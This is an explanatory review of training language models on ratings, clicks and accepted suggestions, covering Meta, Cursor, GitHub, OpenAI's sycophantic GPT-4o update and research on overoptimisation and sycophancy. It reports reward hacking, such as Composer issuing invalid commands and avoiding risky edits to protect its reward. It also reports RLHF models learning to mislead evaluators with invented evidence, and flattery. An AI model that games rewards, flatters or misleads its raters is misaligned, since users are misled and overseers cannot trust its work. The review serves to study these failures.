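Nie and colleagues tracked predicted ratings, people's comparisons and results in use while they trained Meta's AI characters on annotators' choices. Before the public launch in July 2024, they asked people to chat with two versions at once and choose the better of the two replies. The software then continued the conversation with one of the replies at random, so that neither version determined its direction. People preferred the third version's replies to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o 37.4% of the time, and the seventh version's 46.2% of the time.

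People preferred each new version to the previous one only slightly more often than not, between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, where 50% means no difference. The reward model scored the new version higher in 53.6% to 57.6% of cases. For example, it scored version 4 above version 3 in 57.4% of cases, while people were almost evenly split. People's ratings and the reward model's scores covered different conversations, but in all six comparisons the reward model predicted a larger gain than people saw.

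After the launch, the team A/B tested each of eight releases. Typically, a random 10% of traffic went to the new version for a week and another 10% to the current one. *Engagement breadth* is the average share of days on which a person used the characters. *Engagement depth* is the average amount of use, apparently counted in messages sent, among people who used the characters at least once.

In the table, the win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. Internal traffic is test chats by people such as contractors and researchers.

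| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
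| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues emphasise that seven of the eight releases raised engagement. Seven raised its breadth and seven raised its depth, but only six raised both. Of those six, only four (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) had statistically significant gains on both measures.

Depth can also rise without anyone chatting more. If 50 people send ten messages each and another 50 send two, the average is six. If half the light users then leave, the average rises 22%, to 7.3. This probably doesn't explain the large increases in depth for versions 11, 13 and 14, because breadth rose as well.

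The tests are good evidence that several releases engaged people more, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused this, because the releases also changed other things. Version 9 let characters make pictures on request, and version 10 let them send pictures unprompted. The team links both releases' gains in breadth to the pictures.

Two further A/B tests changed only the training. Using prompts from recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, and switching the reinforcement learning method from a form of DPO to GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%. How a company trains on ratings evidently matters, but no reported test compared a model trained on ratings with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

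### The failure of version 12

Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted, meaning that training had pushed it towards replies to which the reward model gave high but unreliable scores. On user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any release. But breadth barely changed, depth fell, and on internal traffic version 12's replies scored higher only 43.7% of the time.

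Among the seven releases other than version 12, those with a higher win rate on user traffic tended to gain more in breadth (the table gives a correlation of 0.85). With version 12 included, the correlation falls to 0.50. A predicted rating can therefore be a good guide for several releases and then fail without any sign of this in the rating itself.

The team responded by setting a ceiling of 65% on the win rate and an ideal of 60%. It reports that later versions stayed within these limits, but by its own figures version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic. That version also had the largest breadth gain, and version 11 had done well too with a win rate above the ceiling. The gap between the two kinds of traffic looks like a better warning sign, since it was 27 percentage points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for the rest. With only one clear failure, though, it's impossible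 to know whether either rule would detect the next one.

The failure also gave the team a reason not to train directly on predicted thumbs-ups. This had looked promising at first, because a model that predicted thumbs-ups ranked versions much as the main reward model did, but the team found several biases in people's clicks. People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and tended to wait for the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups could learn to give a long answer instead of asking. Many thumbs-ups also came at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common.

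The predictor could also do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply, because romantic role-play and requests for pictures attract different proportions of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the person had seemed earlier in the conversation. An editor's clicks could have similar biases. If she mostly clicks thumbs-up on boots because she likes the boot range, a model that predicts her clicks may learn to recognise boots.

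### What engagement leaves out

People may send more messages because they enjoy the conversation, but also because they keep having to correct the character or find it hard to stop. Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether using the characters more left people better off. They also did not aim to make the characters more accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed.

| Test | Llama 3 70B (baseline) | Version 7 | Version 14 |
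|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Hard mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5% | 84.8% | 86.7% |

By version 14, the model's general knowledge was slightly better than the baseline's, but its programming had become much worse. This may not matter to Meta, because a character on Instagram rarely needs to write programs. A retailer that used one model for both product descriptions and stock calculations would have to test it on both tasks after training.

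The table also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The paper's summary reports that instruction following rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, but the 59.2% is for version 2, an early model from the same project. Version 7 was slightly worse than the baseline model. The evidence of progress is better for following instructions for a particular character. An AI judge found violations in 26.6% of version 2's replies and 5.8% of version 8's, though on a broader set of tests the rate fell only from about 27% to 16%.

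The reward models also went out of date. In tests on recorded conversations, one that used ratings up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its own period, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. In tests on live chats, its agreement on later batches was about 50%, no better than chance. Each new batch of ratings restored the accuracy, so Meta had to keep collecting them. A retailer that pays for one large set of ratings might likewise find that it no longer suits the model's drafts after two more rounds of training.

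### Training on clicks

A company can also train a model on what people do with its outputs instead of asking them to rate those outputs. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta tool that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit the suggestions and chooses which to run, so a person still approves each text.

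Advertisers had often tried several texts with the same picture and audience. Meta made preference pairs from these tests, marking the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better. It trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the writing model's reward, with a penalty for long texts. Meta also tried a reward model that predicted the click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

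From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this click-trained model or one trained only to imitate good advertisements. Over the ten weeks, advertisers with the click-trained model had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. All the researchers are current or former Meta employees.

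Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests that they liked its texts better. Some of the extra clicks may be due to the larger number of variations, since Meta's system favours the best performer and had more to choose from.

This is strong evidence that training a model on clicks can increase clicks. It doesn't show that people bought more. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to use.

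Suppose the retailer's jacket advertisement gets 10,000 views. At a click rate of 3.1% it gets 310 clicks, and if 5% of those people buy and keep the jacket, the retailer makes 15 or 16 lasting sales. At 3.3% it gets 330 clicks, but lasting sales don't rise if the share who buy and keep the jacket falls to 4.7%. Describing the jacket as waterproof could easily cause such a fall, because some of the extra shoppers would leave when they read about the untaped seams and others would return the jacket when it leaked in the rain. The researchers don't report checking the texts' accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment whether false claims became more common.

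The test also cannot show whether the gain would last through repeated training, because Meta trained the model once on past data. A small retailer would struggle to run a similar test, because even with almost 35,000 advertisers, the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

### Accepted code suggestions

Cursor, which makes programming software, trains on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Its Tab model suggests the next change to a program as someone types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

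0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's training favours making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor releases each new version and needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to collect responses for the next round of training.

According to Cursor, the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but see fewer unwanted ones. For instance, if they used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of every 79, and reject 49 instead of 70. This helps programmers who find unwanted suggestions disruptive, but it isn't evidence that the model writes better code.

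A programmer may also accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so whether edits stay in the code is a more demanding measure than whether they are accepted. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test of Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. After this kind of training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the greater satisfaction. These are Cursor's claims about its own product, and it gives no sample size or margin of error.

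Cursor also described a problem in training its model Composer, which has to issue commands to other software, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid command, so issuing one never lowered the reward. Composer learnt to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid commands as bad examples.

Later, Composer learnt to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until staff noticed and changed the reward. A model trained to lower the retailer's edit rate could similarly learn to write very short descriptions, which would need few corrections but leave out details shoppers need.

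GitHub improved a similar tool in its Copilot coding assistant without training on users' ratings. A large AI model graded the suggestions during training, and the company updated the grading criteria as it found new faults. In A/B tests, the November release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous version and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. By the same calculation as for Cursor, programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. Cursor's figures look similar, so a higher acceptance rate doesn't show that learning from users in particular caused it.

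GitHub also reports that over one summer it tested nearly thirty candidate models and found none good enough to replace the one in use. Companies usually announce only the models they release, so published gains are probably larger than those from a typical round of training.

An earlier attempt had failed because the company trained the model on pull requests, which leave out the edits that programmers make along the way and abandon. The model did worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. Similarly, a retailer that keeps only its published descriptions has no record of which drafts its editors rejected or what they changed.

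### Training every night

*Learning through Discernment* put small models through many more rounds of training, in 127 simulated runs of up to a year. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters and attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night, software trained them on the attempts that had been accepted. Acceptance was based on the true outcome, the model's own judgment or a separate program's reading of the user's reaction, depending on the experiment. Most runs took place in a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. Models were scored from 0 to 100 on a fixed set of test tasks.

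When the true outcome was used as the judge, the average score rose from 13 to 62 within a week. One of these runs continued for a year, and its score stayed between 55 and 64 after the early rise. Five other year-long runs used the model's own judgement, made after it saw the user's reaction. Their average score reached 52 around day 6, had returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A test in the first week would have shown a large gain in these runs too.

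Even in the successful runs, nearly all the gain came from learning to complete a purchase, and none came from choosing better products. Before training, the models bought something in 19% of test tasks, and those purchases scored 67 on average. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they bought something in 99% of tasks, but the average score fell to 63.

The separate program worked fairly well with simulated shoppers who reacted plainly. With more realistic shoppers, three of five runs collapsed on the first day. In each of these runs, the model had trained on one to three failed attempts that ended with the shopper politely giving up. In one case the model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the program gave this reaction the top score.

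The later, two-question version of the program mistook 1.0% of these reactions for success, down from 15.8%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but only between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most a tenth of their lessons were failed attempts, so bad examples can't fully explain the drop. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the runs that used true outcomes, but the researcher did not test whether this caused the drop.

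Across 97 of the shop runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14. The rank correlation is −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. Without the runs judged by true outcomes, the correlation is −0.61.

The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the runs started from about the same level. In 20 of the runs, a separate program read the users' reactions. Seven of these 20 trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with a score of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run never trained on anything.

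### When the user cannot see the result

In another experiment, the models worked in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A model succeeded if it made the right changes in a database that the customer couldn't see. Customers often thanked the model for work it had not done, including one who had asked it to cancel all their upcoming flights.

The program classified the customers' thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. Interpreting reactions more accurately could not have solved this, because the customers didn't know about the failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23% to 4%.

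The larger model's score also fell, from 23% to 13%, when it was trained only on attempts that had actually succeeded. About three quarters of those attempts were at airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often. The model improved on airline tasks but got worse at the shop's tasks and at telephone support, which it had never practised. There were only three runs of each kind and the tests were small, so the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. But the result suggests that training on accurate examples can still make a model worse if they cover the work unevenly. The retailer could have this problem if most of its approved descriptions were of T-shirts, which are easy to describe, and few were of climbing equipment.

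These customers are like a shopper who rates a jacket's description before wearing the jacket in the rain. Returns and complaints come later and are more useful, though only some disappointed customers return a product or complain.

The collapses themselves may not happen at the retailer. The models were far smaller than those companies normally use for writing, all the users were simulated, and training every night on a handful of examples is unusual. An editor's approvals also normally contain far fewer errors than the lessons in these runs. About 2% of the approvals were wrong in the earlier example of an editor's log, while 17% to 47% of the lessons were failures in runs where the model judged itself. The retailer would reach that range only if its drafts were as poor as in the edit-rate example, where 17% of approvals were wrong at first and 33% were wrong once the editors had become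 less careful.

### Comparing with the first model

Repeated training can also cause a decline too slow to show up in any single test. Suppose the retailer retrains its model every month, and each round raises the share of faulty descriptions by half a percentage point. Comparing 900 descriptions from the new model with 900 from the previous one each month would almost never detect this. After a year, the rate would have risen from 5% to 11%, but all twelve tests might have found no significant change.

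The retailer can guard against this by keeping the original model and including it in every test. Comparing the first model with the twelfth, again using 900 descriptions from each, would almost certainly reveal the increase. The same editor should check both sets in random order without knowing which model wrote which, since her standards may also have changed over the year.

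## When models learn to please their raters

Comparing a new model with the first one can show that quality has fallen, but not why. The model may have learnt to write what raters like, even when it is wrong. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *Overoptimisation* means training a model so hard on a predicted rating that the prediction keeps rising while real quality falls. Either can occur without the other. For example, training can make a model's descriptions longer and longer without making them sycophantic, and a model can be sycophantic before it is trained on ratings.

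### How a small error in the reward grows

Suppose the retailer's marketing manager asks for a description of "our new waterproof jacket", but the product record lists only a water-repellent coating. The starting model has a 0.9 probability of writing a sound draft, which says "water-resistant", and a 0.1 probability of writing a flattering draft, which repeats her mistake. The reward model scores the flattering draft one point higher because raters tended to like drafts that agreed with the request.

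Under the RLHF formula, training multiplies the odds of the flattering draft by exp(1/beta). When beta is 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, and the draft's share rises from 10% to 23%. When beta is 0.25, the multiplier is about 55, and the share rises from 10% to 86%. The reward model is equally wrong in both cases, but the lower beta means training harder on it. The average predicted reward rises both times, so a developer who watches only that number would see an improvement.

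Training does harm from the start in this example because the reward model gets the only comparison wrong. But ratings are usually right about some things, so quality may rise first and fall later. Suppose the model can write three drafts. The reward model gives 0 to a clumsy but accurate draft, 2 to a clear and accurate one, and 3 to a flattering, false one. A careful editor would give them 5, 8 and 0 out of 10.

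| Training | Clumsy, accurate | Clear, accurate | Flattering, false | Average reward | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Beta = 1 | 16% | 78% | 5% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Beta = 0.5 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Beta = 0.25 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 2.6 | 3.3 |

With beta at 1, clear drafts mostly replace clumsy ones, and the average mark rises. With harder training, few clumsy drafts remain, so most of the further gain in reward comes from replacing clear drafts with false ones. With beta at 0.25, the predicted reward is highest, but the average mark is far below the starting model's.

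### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Overoptimisation is expensive to study with human raters, because they would have to judge new outputs at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to pick the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of those choices. They then optimised a language model's output against one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to score the results.

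They did this in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes n outputs and software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

- reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)
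- best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that value, d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked it on values up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, though a current model may learn from fewer.

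The penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping the training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The pattern extends beyond these long-obsolete models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. Correcting for output length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Version 12 of Meta's AI characters looks like an example from a real product, since it had the highest predicted ratings but no clear gain in use.

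Developers don't know the shape of the curve in advance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. A retailer therefore can't look up how far it can safely train a model on its 5,000 ratings.

The gold model had learnt from people's ratings, so the experiment can measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, but not how much harm the raters' own mistakes do.

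### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that go with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

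OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

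Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

An example with invented figures shows how that can happen (OpenAI gives none for the separate changes). Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison 0.2 points towards flattery. If each change is tested alone, the honest answer still leads by 0.3. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, and training then makes flattery more common. The episode is good evidence that clicks can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed.

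Before release, the company's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its change in tone and style.

OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. They were not an independent check on the new signal, because the clicks had also helped to train the model. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, training on clicks produces more flattery, which then gets more thumbs-ups in the test. There were fewer testers and their objections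 were vaguer, but they were judging something other than immediate approval.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its other evaluations. In some cases volunteers would try new models before launch. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to explain even small changes and their known limitations.

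OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is much harder to measure. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may regret it a year later, but is unlikely to go back and click thumbs-down on the old reply.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

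Raters reward agreement to some extent. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

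In a second experiment, crowdworkers who could not look anything up compared two replies to a user's misconception. One reply agreed convincingly, and the other corrected the user and explained why. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

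When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeable reply higher 95% of the time. A draft that explains why a jacket can't be called waterproof may therefore score higher than one that merely drops the word. The researchers selected each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts, so these errors were unusually persuasive, and the figures are weak evidence of how often raters go wrong on ordinary text.

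Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, distinguish deserved from undeserved agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had an AI model grade replies in three collections of human choices. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other reply in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of choices from annotators in five countries, created to study differences in values.

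Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with valid claims, which isn't sycophancy. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators slightly favoured less agreeable replies. People judging answers to their own questions may want support, while paid annotators told to consider different values may not. But the people and questions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

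### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters can also reward errors they would have rejected with more time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models with ordinary RLHF methods, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then judged whether outputs from before and after the training were correct, without knowing which were which.

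The 35 people who judged the reading answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they must have relied heavily on the model's own argument for its answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

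After RLHF, the evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs. They approved 6.0 or 9.4 points more of the reading answers, depending on which of two reward models the researchers had used in training. The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases.

| Reward model for reading answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
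|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgements of answers to reading questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Trained on choices from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |

In the first case, the evaluators' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%. If the same happened to the retailer's editors and 5% of drafts were faulty, the residual error rate would rise from about 2.1% to 3.3%, even though the model made no more errors than before. An organisation that trains a model on its reviewers' approvals should therefore test the reviewers again afterwards, with new planted errors.

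No one had told either model to mislead people, but the evaluators' comments suggest that after training, the reading model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and gave consistent arguments for false answers. The comments also suggest that the programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common mistakes that people check for. The researchers had rewarded it only for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people tend to write simple tests.

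Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The tight time limits also helped bad arguments succeed, although many editors work under similar pressure. Wen and colleagues show that this can happen under ordinary training, but not that it always does.

### Advice that people rate highly

Personal advice often can't be checked against a record. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint of a study that Science published in 2026). Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, in 51% of these cases, the models responded that the writer was not at fault.

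The researchers then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read one AI reply. In the second, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either sycophantic or more critical advice.

| Effect of sycophantic advice | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
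|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trained on these ratings would favour the sycophantic advice.

The critical advice was less clearly better for people's own conflicts than for the imagined ones, where other people had widely agreed that the writer was wrong. The researchers had asked participants for ambiguous conflicts of their own, so some participants may have been in the right, and an apology isn't always the best response. The researchers also measured what participants said they would do, not what they did.

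Training models to increase sales can also reward inaccuracy. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches that won over simulated customers, which were themselves language models. Simulated sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. The experiment is limited because simulated customers never use the products or return them.

### The dispute over where sycophancy comes from

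In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when training on human ratings will increase sycophancy. They consider prompts that contain a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. With light training, sycophancy on a prompt increases if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With stronger training, it increases if they have the higher average of exp(reward/beta), so a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to increase it.

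The increase also depends on how likely the starting model is to agree with the false belief. If p is that probability, the change is proportional to both p × (1 − p) and the difference between those averages. Training therefore increases agreement only slightly when the starting model almost never agrees with the belief.

The reward difference in turn depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. This average can favour a different kind of answer than a count of wins does. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth. The log-odds are about 0.2 for each of the nine and −2.9 for the last, which average about −0.1, so the reward favours correction even though raters lean towards agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

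The proof assumes unlimited ratings and perfect training, so the researchers also tested real reward models. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The same ratings can therefore make a model more sycophantic about some subjects and less so about others.

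In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They ran three tests on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it agreed with an opinion the user had stated, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured how far its advice protected the user's self-image, for instance by accepting a doubtful premise.

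| Test | Model | After initial training | After supervised training | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
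| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

On the third test, nearly all the increase came before preference training. The same is broadly true of the second test, except for OLMo 3, whose largest increase came in the last stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks of answers. On the first test, all three models scored highest after their initial training. But SmolLM3 then went through an intermediate stage that the table leaves out, and its score was 24.5% when supervised training began. Supervised training raised it to 53.4%.

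Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points. This is good evidence that such training was not the main source of sycophancy in these models.

This doesn't entirely rule out human raters as a cause of sycophancy. Larger commercial models that had already had preference training sometimes wrote the examples for supervised training, so raters' liking for agreement could have reached the small models through those examples. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure based on the models' internal activity. This was the expected direction, though the effect on the finished models was small and uneven.

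The two papers are compatible. Shapira and colleagues prove how a given reward will change a given starting model, but their proof doesn't show how sycophantic that model already is. Yang and colleagues measure what happened in three models, but their results can't predict the effect of a different signal, such as ChatGPT users' clicks. From the proof, one would also expect a mixture of increases and decreases in sycophancy if the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

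Part of the dispute is about what to count as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. A wrong claim placed in the question influenced every model, even before fine-tuning, and a claim from a professor had more influence than one from an unreliable stranger. But when a user merely replied that an answer didn't seem right, models without fine-tuning mostly kept it. Fine-tuned models gave up correct answers more often, even after supervised training alone. Further preference training reduced this tendency in one model family and increased it in another.

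That result is hard to reconcile with the first test in the table, in which the models without fine-tuning abandoned correct answers most often. The objections in that test became steadily stronger and included arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues sent a single objection with no reason. Models without fine-tuning also produce many malformed replies in conversation, which makes them hard to grade.

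The origin of the model's sycophancy matters less to the retailer than how its own training changes it. The retailer can send each test request twice, once neutrally and once with a false hint such as "our new waterproof jacket". If false claims appear in 5% of the neutral drafts and 25% of the hinted ones, the hint raises the rate by 20 percentage points. Running this test before and after training shows whether the ratings made the model more sycophantic or whether it was already that way.

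### Remedies

An independent accuracy check is the most useful remedy because it can reveal the problem whatever its cause. In the three-draft example, an editor who compares drafts with the product record would notice when the average mark starts to fall, but the reward model's scores would not show it. The results of the check have to be kept out of training. Wen and colleagues' programming model learnt to pass the two simple tests that determined its reward, and only the tests not used for the reward showed that its programs were no better. A retailer that adds an automatic check for "waterproof" to the reward needs a different check, preferably by a person, to judge the result.

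Limiting the optimisation also helps, but it limits good lessons as much as bad ones. In the two-draft example, the retailer would need a beta of about 5 to keep the flattering draft below 12%. At that setting, an equally rare draft that deserved its one-point advantage would also rise only from 10% to 12%. A limit works best when the reward is mostly right and the errors are rare, as in the three-draft example. Even then, the developer needs the independent check to know when to stop.

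Expert raters should recognise more errors, since the crowdworkers did worst on misconceptions that were hard to spot. But the evaluators who approved most of the wrong answers on the reading task were practised readers who lacked the time to read the passage. A retailer would probably gain more from ordinary raters who have the product record and ten minutes than from an outdoor equipment specialist who has neither.

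Shapira and colleagues also suggest that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, though the large gap in Chatbot Arena is consistent with it. The marketing manager who believes the jacket is waterproof is the wrong person to rate the draft that says so, and having a colleague rate it instead takes no extra work.

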